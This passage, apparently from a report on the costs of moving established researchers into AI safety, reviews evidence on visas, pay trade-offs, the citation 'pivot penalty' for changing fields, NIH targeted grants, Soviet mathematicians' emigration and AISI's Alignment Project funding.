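Visas probably restrict more people. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, requires an employer to sponsor the applicant. Companies generally have to enter an annual lottery for new H-1Bs, while universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt. METR says it can likely sponsor a lottery-exempt visa for its technical posts. A foreign postdoc with a university's H-1B could therefore move to METR without entering the lottery, but might have to win a place in it before joining Anthropic. Anthropic sponsors visas, though not for every role or candidate.

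In Britain, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical recruits must meet the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. A Brazilian might therefore be eligible for an engineering job at the institute but not a policy research one. Some posts also require security vetting, which usually calls for at least two years of recent UK residence at the lower levels and ten or more at the highest.

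Non-competes and visa problems are switching costs, and a higher salary makes up for them only if the move is still possible.

### Accepting less pay for better work

More attractive work at least partly offsets a lower salary. Economists use the term compensating differential for the difference in pay that makes up for a good or bad feature of a job. Other things being equal, an employer can pay less for pleasant work and must pay more for dangerous work.

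Scott Stern tested whether this happens in science in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Some companies let their researchers pursue and publish their own work, and Stern gave two reasons this might affect pay. Scientists may enjoy it and accept less money, which he called the preference effect. It may also give a company earlier access to useful discoveries, which he called the productivity effect. Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that the productivity effect raises pay if companies share the gains with their researchers.

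Either effect is hard to see by comparing different people's salaries. Suppose one biologist has an offer of $80,000 from a company that allows publishing and $90,000 from one that doesn't. A more talented biologist has offers of $120,000 and $130,000 from the same two companies. Each would have to give up $10,000 to publish. But if the first takes the job without publishing and the second takes the job with it, the company that allows publishing seems to pay $30,000 more.

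Stern avoided this mistake by comparing job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist, using researcher fixed effects to remove differences in salary level between people. Offers from science-oriented employers paid less, even when he left out academic jobs, so the result wasn't just a difference between universities and companies. This finding depended critically on the fixed effects, as we would expect from the example.

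Because the two effects work in opposite directions, the discount Stern measured could be smaller than what the biologists would have been willing to give up. It also can't simply be applied to AI safety. People with several offers are probably stronger candidates than most, and the average combines scientists who would give up a great deal to publish with others who don't care about publishing. And Stern was studying the freedom to do science, while somebody who joins a safety nonprofit may be accepting less pay because of its mission.

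His result suggests that salary overstates what an academic would gain from moving to a company. Anthropic says its researchers work as one team on a few large projects rather than on smaller puzzles, and it looks for people who prefer collaboration to extensive solo work. METR's current opening is mainly for running and improving evaluations, with more emphasis on engineering than on research science. At either organisation, the biologist might earn several times her present salary and still miss choosing her own questions. A university post in AI safety would let her keep more of that freedom, but probably for much less money.

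### Becoming a beginner again

A researcher who has spent ten years becoming an expert may also dislike being a beginner again. The evidence on this is mostly testimony. The fullest account comes from Successif and draws on more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. Its advisers describe experts who suddenly feel they lack basic knowledge and think they are too old to change or have nothing to contribute. Some worry about money or moving house, and some feel guilty towards their families, employers or long-standing colleagues.

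These feelings can also slow the move. According to Successif, some people spend too long on courses because studying feels safer than applying for jobs or approaching strangers. A biologist who needs six months of training might therefore take a year, and lose another six months' pay. Successif also thinks people with more experience may take longer to find a suitable post, because their expertise fits fewer jobs. One person it advised spoke to about 100 people before finding a role.

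These accounts cover only people who were interested enough to ask for help. They leave out scientists who were put off earlier by the loss of status, and they don't include a comparison with people who changed to other fields. Successif also has a reason to be encouraging, since it is inviting readers to join its programme. It regards many of the doubts as irrational. That seems right about someone who thinks a career in management is worthless to a safety organisation, but a professor who doubts she will get a post that may attract a thousand applicants is being realistic.

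Researchers could get better evidence by asking senior scientists to choose between hypothetical safety posts that differ only in salary and seniority, then working out how much more a junior post would have to pay for them to accept it. If most would take the junior post for a few thousand pounds more, loss of status would be a minor part of the switching cost. If many refused it at any salary on offer, raising pay would do little to recruit them, and employers might do better to offer them senior posts.

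## How a researcher's work fares after a change of subject

The 40 per cent transferability in the structural biologist's worked example was an invented number. Studies of how researchers' papers do after a change of subject give some idea of a realistic number. They cover science in general, and the main studies have no separate results for people who moved into AI safety.

Most of what follows draws on *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Hill, Yin and colleagues. One of those colleagues is Benjamin Jones, whose argument about the burden of knowledge implies that leaving a field should be getting harder. The team calculated how far each new paper was from its author's earlier work, then checked how often papers at each distance became highly cited. More distant papers became highly cited less often, which the team called the pivot penalty.

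### How far a paper is from home

Hill and colleagues compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the same author's papers cited over the previous three years. If *old* and *new* are the two lists of counts, with one number for each journal, then

pivot size = 1 − (old · new) / (|old| × |new|).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the lists. It is 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if it cites none of them. Pivot size therefore runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

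Suppose the biologist's recent papers cite a structural biology journal 40 times and a biochemistry journal 30 times. Her new paper cites the structural biology journal 30 times and a machine-learning journal 40 times. Multiplying the counts for each journal and adding the products gives 40 × 30 + 30 × 0 + 0 × 40 = 1,200. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is 50 in both cases. The cosine similarity is 1,200 / (50 × 50) = 0.48, so the pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

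Three COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had studied an earlier coronavirus in camels, and then wrote about isolating the new one, had a pivot size of 0.18. Another, who had worked on vaccines and immune responses for HIV and influenza before writing about a COVID-19 vaccine, had a pivot size of 0.51. A third, who had modelled crime patterns and then wrote about forecasting the pandemic, had a pivot size of 0.95.

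Even ordinary papers score fairly high, because researchers rarely cite the same journals in the same proportions twice. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports a median of 0.60 for papers on other subjects that year.

### The penalty across science

A paper counts as a hit if it is among the most-cited 5 per cent from its field and year, so the average hit rate is 5 per cent. Among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, Hill and colleagues found that the hit rate fell steadily from 7.4 per cent for the lowest-pivot papers to 2.2 per cent for the highest-pivot ones. Average citations show the same pattern. The lowest-pivot papers get about 30 per cent more than the average for their field and year, and the highest-pivot papers about 55 per cent fewer.

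These figures leave out work that was never published. To check the effect of this, Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, often before a journal has accepted them. Nearly all the lowest-pivot preprints were eventually published, but only two-thirds of the highest-pivot ones were published within five years. If the same were true of research in general, the hit rate for the furthest pivots would be about 1.5 per cent rather than 2.2.

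The penalty appears in 93 per cent of scientific fields, and in 88 per cent it has grown over the past five decades. We would expect this growth from Jones's argument, though other changes in science could also have caused it. Inventors also do worse when they move further from their earlier work. Their patents are hits 8.0 per cent of the time when the pivot is smallest and 3.8 per cent when it is largest.

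An independent reviewer of the 2024 version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), worried that it measured pivots by journal rather than field, and also raised the timing of rewards and the neglect of pivoting's benefits. Hill and colleagues answer the first concern well, because they found a similar penalty when they measured pivots by field. They partly answer the second, because the penalty was also similar when they counted citations over two, five or ten years. The third concern is harder to dismiss, because a paper can be valuable in ways that citation counts don't measure.

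### Comparing a person with herself

Some of the gap between 7.4 and 2.2 per cent may exist because the researchers who pivot most were already less successful. The figures compare papers by different people, and *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) found that scientists whose earlier papers had done well were less likely to change research area for their next one.

Hill and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each researcher's papers with one another. A researcher's lowest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than her other papers, and her highest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. The gap between the two is about 3.9 points, roughly three-quarters of the 5.2-point gap across all papers. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* gives the 2.1 and 1.8 figures as percentages, which would make the penalty look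 trivial, because a 2.1 per cent increase on a 5 per cent hit rate is only a tenth of a point.

Two of the study's regressions suggest that the penalty for a pivot is smaller within one researcher's work than across all researchers. In papers from 2010, the hit rate falls about a third less steeply with pivot size when the comparison is within one person's work. Among researchers with several papers in the same field and journal between 2005 and 2010, it falls 45 per cent less steeply. Differences between people therefore seem to explain between a quarter and nearly half of the raw penalty.

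de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022), in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, also compared researchers with themselves. Among almost 30,000 established biomedical researchers, an increase of one standard deviation in specialisation brought 25 per cent more citations.

Like Stern's comparison of job offers made to the same biologist, these comparisons control for lasting differences between people, but not for things that change. A biologist might leave her subject because she has run out of good ideas, in which case her next papers could have been weak in any subject. Or her highest-pivot paper might be one for which she ran a single experiment as a favour to a colleague. In both cases, something other than the pivot would explain the paper's poor results. But people presumably choose pivots they expect to go well, so the penalty could be larger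 for a randomly chosen researcher than it is in the data.

### Reputation or ideas

A newcomer might do badly because readers in the new field don't know her, or because her ideas there are worse. Both are switching costs, but introductions and well-known co-authors would help with the first, while she would need training to overcome the second.

To separate them, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, where the readers should be much the same. The slope of the penalty was 26 per cent flatter than across all of that person's papers. Reputation might therefore explain about a quarter of the penalty, but this is a rough figure. A journal that covers all of science has many groups of readers, so the test could miss some effects of reputation. Editors may also have rejected the weakest high-pivot papers, which would flatten the slope even if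 reputation had no effect.

The penalty also shows up among people who probably care little about an academic's standing. Patents are 43 per cent less likely to cite the highest-pivot papers than the lowest-pivot ones. When Hill and colleagues used share prices to value companies' patents, the highest-pivot patents were worth 29 per cent less than the lowest-pivot ones.

If reputation were the main cause, senior researchers should suffer much more than junior ones, because they have more of it to leave behind. Across all researchers, the penalty gets steeper with each year of a career, by 1.6 per cent of its starting size. Hill and colleagues call this small, but over thirty years it would make the penalty about 50 per cent steeper. Their estimates comparing papers by the same person go the other way. Among authors who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, the hit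 rate fell for every 0.1 increase in pivot size by 0.50 percentage points in the first three years of a career, 0.37 in the next six and 0.31 after that. These estimates are too imprecise to show that beginners suffer more, and beginners with five papers are unusual. But they give little support to the idea that moving damages a researcher's work much more as she gets older.

Hill and colleagues found that low-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely as high-pivot ones to pass the highest citation thresholds, from the top 10 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent. High-pivot papers were especially scarce at the very top, so large pivots did not make up for frequent failures with occasional extraordinary successes.

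Colleagues and funding don't remove the penalty either. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors tend to write more successful papers, but their hit rates also fall as pivot size rises. The same decline appears in papers with and without a grant. Working with insiders may matter more for getting started than for avoiding the penalty. According to *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, a scholar is more likely to take up a new topic if more of her earlier contacts already work on it, and the biologist probably has few contacts in AI safety.

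That leaves expertise as the most plausible explanation. Earlier research found that highly cited papers mostly combine sources in conventional ways and add a few unusual combinations. High-pivot papers have many unusual combinations but few conventional ones, which suggests that their authors don't know the new field well. But when Hill and colleagues compared papers with similar scores for conventionality and novelty, the penalty was almost as large, so lack of expertise, as they measure it, can't fully explain the penalty. A newcomer may also lack things that a reference list doesn't show, such as a sense of which problems are worth working on.

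### A push and a pull

If an event researchers didn't choose leads them to pivot, a fall in the success of their papers is better evidence that pivoting does harm. Hill and colleagues identified one such event: retraction, when a journal withdraws a paper it no longer considers reliable. A retraction gives researchers who had been building on the paper a reason to work on something else.

A study of 13,455 retracted papers identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction but weren't among its authors. It compared them with 162,793 others who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the second group's, and its hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once,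 pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

Dividing the fall in the hit rate by the rise in pivot size gives an estimate of the penalty that can be compared with the other estimates.

| Comparison | Fall in hit rate for each 0.1 increase in pivot size (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All papers in the 2005–2010 sample | 0.75 |
| Papers by the same person | 0.41 |
| Papers by the same person in the same journal | 0.31 |
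| After a retraction, cited the paper at least once | 1.6 |
| After a retraction, cited the paper more than once | 1.9 |

The retraction estimates are about four times as large as the estimate for papers by the same person. They are correct only if retractions harmed later papers solely by making researchers pivot. But a researcher who learns that her work rests on a false result may also lose months of effort, and the subjects she can move to at short notice may be poor ones.

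A smaller test in psychology shows this problem clearly. In 2015, a large project tried to repeat the findings of 100 psychology papers and failed for 64 of them. Hill and colleagues studied 843 people who had repeatedly cited the papers that failed. These researchers' pivot size rose by only 0.014, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If pivoting alone caused the fall, a pivot 0.1 larger would cut the hit rate by 11 points, more than twice the average hit rate, so something else must have hurt these researchers. The two tests make it more likely that pivoting does some harm, but they are a poor guide to how much.

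COVID-19 resembles AI safety more closely, because it pulled researchers towards a new problem instead of pushing them out of an old one. Hill and colleagues analysed 83,000 papers on COVID-19 and 2.63 million on other subjects, all from 2020. The papers had had little time to collect citations, so the study judged each by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. COVID-19 papers did better than average, presumably because editors and readers wanted them, but they did less well the further their authors had moved from their previous work. The median pivot size was large, at 0.82, so this penalty reduced what the authors gained from the demand.

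The penalty was much less widespread for COVID-19 papers. It appeared in 59.5 per cent of the 111 fields with enough papers to check, compared with 89.5 per cent of fields for other papers from that year. A field could qualify with as few as 20 papers, so chance may have hidden the penalty in some of them. Or distance may matter less when a problem is so new that nobody has worked on it for long.

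Experience didn't keep scientists away from COVID-19 research either. In more than 80 per cent of fields, the people who wrote about COVID-19 were on average further into their careers and had more successful earlier work than those who didn't. Lock-in evidently doesn't stop established researchers from writing a paper on something urgent. But most could do so without leaving their jobs, which is much easier than what the biologist is considering.

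### Changing often and changing once

Other studies of topic switching seem to disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Become a better you* (2021) gives the example of a scientist who writes eight papers on one topic and then eight on another. She has changed direction with a single switch, whereas someone who alternates between the same two topics switches constantly without any lasting change of direction.

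For a single change of direction, like the one the biologist is considering, *Become a better you* found that larger changes tend to go with higher-impact work. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes the findings as reassuring for early-career researchers who want to start something new. But this is a correlation, and it may arise because successful scientists find it easier to change direction. Any comparison of work before and after a move would also leave out people who moved and then stopped publishing.

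The link between frequent switching and research performance depends on career stage. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that scientists who switched more often in their first twelve years published less and had fewer citations per paper. Later in their careers, the most productive scientists switched more often than others. The paper suggests that young scientists may switch repeatedly because nothing they try is working. Senior scientists may switch often because they have students working on several topics at once. Neither finding shows how a single well-planned move would affect a researcher's work.

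Past success explains much of the apparent harm from switching. In *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, scientists who explored more had less successful careers overall, but among those with similar records over their first ten years, the amount they had explored barely predicted how well they did later. The scientists with the best prospects tended to switch often but to nearby topics. This is roughly consistent with the pivot penalty, which is smallest for short moves.

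Early exploration may also have benefits that take years to appear. The Institute for Future Initiatives at the University of Tokyo summarises research by Pauline Mattsson and Sotaro Shibayama on scientists who explored topics by trial and error early in their careers. These scientists developed creative skills that weren't tied to one subject, and the benefits lasted more than ten years after they switched topics. If this is right, trying several subjects during a doctorate may make a later move into AI safety easier.

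### Do outsiders have an advantage?

Many people believe that newcomers can see past assumptions that insiders share. If they are right, outsiders could produce more than their share of the work that changes a field, even if they get fewer citations on average. One way to look for such work is to measure disruption. A paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on, which suggests that it has replaced that work.

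Switching topics looks much better when papers are judged by how disruptive they are. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, describes a 2025 study by Yang of 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers. A one-standard-deviation increase in topic switching made papers 39 per cent more likely to be disruptive. The inventory also mentions research showing that highly disruptive papers increasingly fail to attract many citations, so Yang and Hill could both be right.

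*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) looked at 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. Generalists and specialists both became less likely to write a highly disruptive paper as they aged, but late-career generalists were about as likely to write one as early-career specialists. Generalists also published fewer papers a year. The sample excludes shorter careers, so the study can't show how many generalists lost their jobs because they published too little.

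The measure itself could make outsiders look more disruptive than they are. An outsider who doesn't know a field's standard papers won't cite them. When later authors cite her work alongside those papers, it can look as though her work replaced the earlier literature, when she had only overlooked it. This could affect high-pivot papers, which contain few conventional combinations of sources.

Other evidence suggests that breakthroughs usually come from people working within a subject. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) analysed 40.9 million articles and found that those with more unusual combinations of sources were less disruptive. Among 2,461 papers that existed in more than one version, the more unusual the sources became between versions, the less disruptive the paper was. Disruptive papers tended to replace a dominant idea within their own topic, while papers with unusual combinations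 tended to carry an existing idea into a new topic. High-pivot papers mostly do the latter, so the biologist would be more likely to bring a useful method into AI safety than to overturn its main ideas. These findings are hard to reconcile with Yang's result, unless most topic switches are much smaller than a move between fields.

How a study defines a newcomer also matters. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with a larger share of beginners wrote more disruptive papers. The correlation was only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in disruption. The study defined a beginner as someone who had never published before. The biologist has published for years, so she would count as experienced even in her first week in AI safety.

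Staying in one field also has a drawback. A study of more than 12.5 million scientists found that they produce less disruptive work as they age. In Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age*, co-author Lingfei Wu says this is because they build on their own earlier work instead of pursuing new lines of research. The biologist's papers in her present field may therefore become less original even if they are still cited.

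### Applying the penalty to AI safety

The figures for individual researchers give a rough check on the worked example. If the biologist's papers normally have a 5 per cent chance of being hits, a paper at the furthest distance from her earlier work would have a chance of about 3.2 per cent, which is 64 per cent of the usual. Hill and colleagues get a similar result, about 60 per cent of the usual chance, for a paper in a broad field that is new to its author, although that figure relies on comparisons between people. Both figures look better than a transferability of 40 per cent, but they apply only to papers that she manages to write. If retraining halved the number of papers she wrote in her first year, she would have only 32 per cent of her usual expected hits that year.

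Whether that is a good trade for her depends on the value of the papers, which citations don't measure. A widely cited paper may change nothing, and a company may delay a dangerous model because of a safety test that never appears in a journal. At 64 per cent of her usual chance of success, a successful safety paper would have to be worth just over one and a half times as much as a successful biology paper to make up for the penalty. Somebody who thinks AI safety is the more important problem may find that condition easy to meet. It is harder if most of the value comes from a few exceptional papers, because large pivots produce especially few of those.

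The penalty may also shrink after the first few papers. Hill and colleagues measure how far each paper is from its author's previous three years of work, so by her fourth year of publishing on AI safety, the biologist's papers would no longer count as large pivots. They found a similar penalty when they compared each paper with all of its author's earlier work, but they didn't follow people through a lasting move. Dashun Wang, who co-led the study, told Physics World that changing direction seems difficult and costly "at least initially". He suggested that institutions give people who pivot protected time and pair them with established scholars in the new field.

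Larry Abbott had no standing in neuroscience when he moved there from particle physics. As he told Physics Today (2024), the neuroscientist Eve Marder mentored him, and publishing with her gave him legitimacy in the field. The US Department of Energy, which had funded his physics, overlooked the change until he won a neuroscience grant. Magazines are more likely to cover successful moves than failed ones, but his account shows what help he needed.

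The penalty has grown over five decades and is patchy among COVID-19 papers. Both findings fit the idea that a newcomer has less to learn in a young field such as AI safety, but neither is strong evidence, because a pandemic researcher still needed to know some virology or epidemiology. The exceptions within computer science add little, since three small fields, including distributed computing and computer hardware, show no penalty but the larger ones do. Computer scientists also often publish in conference proceedings, which databases tend to treat as a new journal every year, so someone who never changes subject can seem to have made a large pivot.

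A better test would study the people who wrote the 1,282 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* counted at AI conferences in 2025. Researchers could measure how far each author had moved from their earlier work, treating each conference as one journal across all years, and then ask experienced safety staff to rate the papers without seeing the authors' names. They would also need to follow the authors for several years, including those who gave up, to see whether the penalty disappears.

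The biologist can reduce the likely penalty by choosing an area of AI safety close to her current work. If she studied the inner workings of language models, she would cite almost none of the work she cites now, so her pivot size would be close to 1. If she tested whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen, she would still draw on a good deal of biology, so her move might be more like the vaccine researcher's than the crime modeller's.

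## What it takes to move researchers to a new subject

If the structural biologist's first papers on AI safety are likely to do worse than her papers in biology, she will need a good reason to write them. A funder could offer her money, or her prospects in biology could get worse. Economists have studied the first of these in medical research and the second in mathematics. The evidence on AI safety, however, comes mostly from funders' own accounts of their grants. These accounts give much more detail about who won the grants than about what the winners did next.

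### The price of a small change

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, gives most of its grants to scientists who propose their own topics. It also regularly sets aside $2 million to $3 million for proposals on one narrow topic, such as opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Scientists who already work close to the topic can apply without changing much, but those who work further away have to decide whether the chance of a grant is worth changing direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these decisions to infer how much money compensates scientists for doing so.

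To measure the change, he compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that finds related articles in a medical database. For two documents a and b, it calculates

similarity(a, b) = Σ wⱼ(a) × wⱼ(b), where wⱼ(x) = λⱼ(x) × √(1/fⱼ).

The sum runs over all topics j. The term λⱼ(x) grows with the number of times topic j comes up in document x, and fⱼ is how common the topic is across all documents. Two documents score highly if both cover the same rare topics heavily. If one shared topic is a hundred times rarer than another, and both come up equally often, the rarer one adds a hundred times as much to the score. Unlike Hill and colleagues' measure of a pivot, which requires a finished paper, Myers's score can be calculated before anyone does the research. He could therefore include scientists who applied unsuccessfully and those who never applied.

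He then modelled the choice to apply as

chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(money on offer) + δ × (expected number of rivals) + other features of the call and the scientist.

A larger sum attracts more rivals, which partly cancels its appeal. Myers could see how many people applied, but not how many each scientist had expected. Using the actual number would be misleading, because a call with some hidden attraction appeals to everyone at once, making it look as though scientists enjoy competition. He instead predicted each person's chance of applying from the call's known features and its similarity to their work, then added up the predictions for everyone else. This works if one scientist's closeness to a topic affects other scientists' decisions only by making that scientist more likely to compete.

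Across the 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call in the data, the average chance of applying was about 5.5 in 10,000. In one set of estimates in Myers's appendix, raising similarity by one standard deviation added 17.5 in 10,000 to that chance, while raising the money by one standard deviation added only 4.1. Most of the effect of similarity comes from the closest scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

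Comparing the two effects gives an estimate of how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. Myers's published abstract calls the switching costs of science large but gives no figure. In a summary for general readers, Myers estimates that a scientist would want roughly $4 million in expected funds to change her work by 30 per cent. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Over the four or five years of a typical grant, that would also come to $4 million or more, although the two changes may not be the same size.

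A standard deviation is a small change of subject. In one of Myers's examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV. Switching to language models would be a much larger change for the virologist.

The $4 million is research money, which a scientist spends on staff and equipment and can't take home. It is also an expected amount, so if she had a 40 per cent chance of winning, she would want a grant of $10 million. The average grant in Myers's comparison of award sizes was worth about $2 million in total. But the $4 million estimate may be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in neglected research areas. If they offer more money for the topics that scientists find least attractive, money will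 seem to influence scientists' choices less than it really does.

### What the money bought

Myers also checked whether winning changed what scientists did. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and on subjects closer to the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, about when a typical grant would run out. The calls therefore seem to have paid for a temporary change of subject, and a permanent one might cost much more.

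However, the scientists who applied to these calls may have been unusually good. Myers concludes in the published abstract that more productive applicants may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted research. In the earlier draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were only about equal.

His appendix gives some support for the later view. In a simple comparison, winning a targeted grant raised the average prestige of the journals a scientist published in by 16 per cent, and winning an ordinary grant raised it by 8 per cent. With the fullest set of controls for applicants and their projects, both figures were about 7 per cent. We would expect this if the difference between the grants came from the people who applied, but that difference was never large enough to rule out chance.

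Scientists tend to choose moves they expect to go well, so a call for proposals could attract better people than a funder would get by paying randomly chosen scientists to move. It would also mainly attract scientists whose work was already close to the new subject.

### Mathematicians who left a crowded field

After the collapse of the Soviet Union, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about a tenth of the total, and around a third of them settled in the United States. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2012) studied how American mathematicians reacted. Soviet mathematicians had worked for decades with little Western contact and concentrated on different subjects. Ten fields, led by partial and ordinary differential equations, accounted for 53 per cent of Soviet papers but only 37 per cent of American ones. Some Americans therefore suddenly had many new competitors, while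 others had few. Since almost nobody had expected the collapse, the Americans in the crowded fields couldn't have chosen their subjects with this competition in mind.

The American Mathematical Society gave Borjas and Doran records of nearly every American mathematician's publications from 1940 to 2009, sorted into 73 fields. They grouped the Americans who were publishing before 1992 by whether their first paper was in one of the ten Soviet-style fields, then looked at how often each group's later papers were in the other set of fields.

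In the 1980s, mathematicians who had started in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35 per cent of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005 the share had risen to about 50 per cent. Those who had started elsewhere wrote about 20 per cent of their later papers in Soviet-style fields, and this hardly changed. Borjas and Doran compared the two groups, allowing for lasting differences between individuals and changes from year to year, and estimated that the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians raised movement out of the crowded Soviet-style fields by about 12 percentage points.

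This is a large response to a fairly small event. The newcomers increased the number of mathematicians in the country by only 1.1 per cent, though their earlier output equalled 3.4 per cent of American output. An American who had preferred differential equations before 1992 had reason to leave only if the new competition would hurt her more than moving would. Enough specialists left to show that changing fields was not prohibitively hard, but mathematicians who moved took longer to produce their next paper than those who stayed. The rise in first papers outside the crowded fields also came about five years after the arrivals began, which Borjas and Doran think is roughly the time a mathematician needs to learn new methods.

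The most productive mathematicians were less likely to change fields, as were those who had published their first paper at least ten years before 1992 and so probably had tenure. Borjas and Doran think the most productive Americans were less likely to move because they gained from having Soviet experts nearby. They prefer this to the more obvious explanation, that the best and most senior people had more to lose. They point out that after 1992 a change of field added less delay to the work of high-ability mathematicians than to that of others, which is hard to explain if the best people lost more by moving.

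The average shift across all papers was smaller. Among Americans already publishing before 1992, the share of papers in Soviet-style fields fell only from 33.4 to 31.6 per cent. Among mathematicians publishing their first paper, it fell from 32.0 to 25.1 per cent. Much of the adjustment therefore came from beginners choosing other subjects, which was much easier for them than for people who had already specialised.

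### Pull and push

Myers found that money has only a weak effect on whether scientists change subject, even when the new subject is close to their own, while Borjas and Doran found that established specialists leave when their position in their own field worsens. The worked example of the biologist suggests one reason why losses in the old field might move people more than gains in the new one. She broke even in the sixth year. She would break even at the end of the fourth if her work in biology became worth 0.2 less a year, but only in the fifth if fully skilled work in AI safety became worth 0.2 more. The loss in biology counts in full from her first year away, whereas the gain in AI safety counts only to the extent that she has learned the new work.

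That accounts for only a small part of the difference, and the two studies don't provide a fair comparison of push and pull. A biomedical scientist may own single instruments worth more than $100,000 that are useless for another topic, while most mathematicians need little equipment. A professor of mathematics can also change subject and keep the same job, colleagues and pay. The competition from Soviet mathematicians was permanent, whereas an NIH call is usually a one-off. The rush into COVID-19 research shows that a strong enough pull can move many scientists, at least briefly.

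Researchers pushed out of a field may also differ from those drawn to a new one. The scientists who answered NIH calls may have been more productive than average, while the mathematicians who left the crowded fields were less productive. If biology grants became harder to win, AI safety organisations might get more applications from biologists, but few from those with the best prospects in biology. We saw the same problem with graduates in a weak job market.

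Neither study estimates what it would cost to move a researcher into AI safety. Myers's figure covers laboratory budgets, and the researchers kept their jobs and made small changes of subject within medicine. A biologist who needs a salary while she retrains might move for far less than $4 million, while a professor who would have to close a laboratory might turn down more than that.

### Inviting other disciplines in

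The closest thing AI safety has to an NIH call is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with money from governments, companies and charities. It offered each project £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing credits and advice from alignment researchers. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first winners in February 2026. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the funded projects were in eight countries. The grants totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 a project.

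Many of these applicants must have come from outside the established field. McAleese lists 116 AI safety organisations, so even if all of them applied, about 350 other institutions must have applied too. But a university that isn't on his list may still employ people who have worked on alignment for years, and AISI hasn't broken down the applications by field or experience.

According to AISI, the winning projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and forget. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes another project, led by John Duchi, who works in statistics and electrical engineering. His team will study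 what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

Some of the winners had already worked on the subject. One of AISI's three featured projects is from LawZero, a nonprofit that already works on building safe AI. Another is by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the training of AI models more predictable. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Ganguli among the recipients of $16.6 million in alignment grants made in 2022.

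AISI did try to attract outsiders. Its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed people who were only beginning to explore alignment and predicted that solutions would need researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". Each shortlisted team had four weeks to improve its proposal with an adviser from the programme. But applicants had only six weeks to submit a first outline, had to list their five most relevant earlier outputs, and were judged partly on expertise and track record. An economist who studies incentives can meet those conditions with the papers she already has. The structural biologist would find it much harder, unless her project was about biological risks.

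The grants also pay for research without requiring anyone to change career. Bergemann can study alignment and remain a professor of economics at Yale, so he avoids most of the switching costs the biologist would face. He may give the subject a fifth of his time or all of it. With a fifth, AI safety gains some of his expertise, but he hasn't moved into the field. That may still be a good bargain for a funder, who gets an established theorist's ideas without replacing his salary, standing or tenure.

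It is too early to tell whether the winners will stay, and AISI's announcements include no figures on retention. Each team must submit a final report on its findings and deliverables, but this may not show where people work afterwards. Some research has already appeared, such as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which credits the Alignment Project and the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in its acknowledgements. However, a paper written during a grant doesn't show whether the researchers will stay after the grant ends.

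AISI could learn more about the effect of its grants by using Myers's method. It could follow the 41 shortlisted teams that got no funding as well as the 60 that won, and compare winners and losers whose proposals had similar scores. If the losing economists went on to study alignment anyway, the grants made less difference than the winners' papers would suggest.

The winners will also need funding for their next projects. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Our priority research areas* said applications would reopen that summer. By August, the programme's main page, *The Alignment Project*, described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The effect of NIH calls faded within about five years, so a single round of funding may not keep a professor on a new subject.

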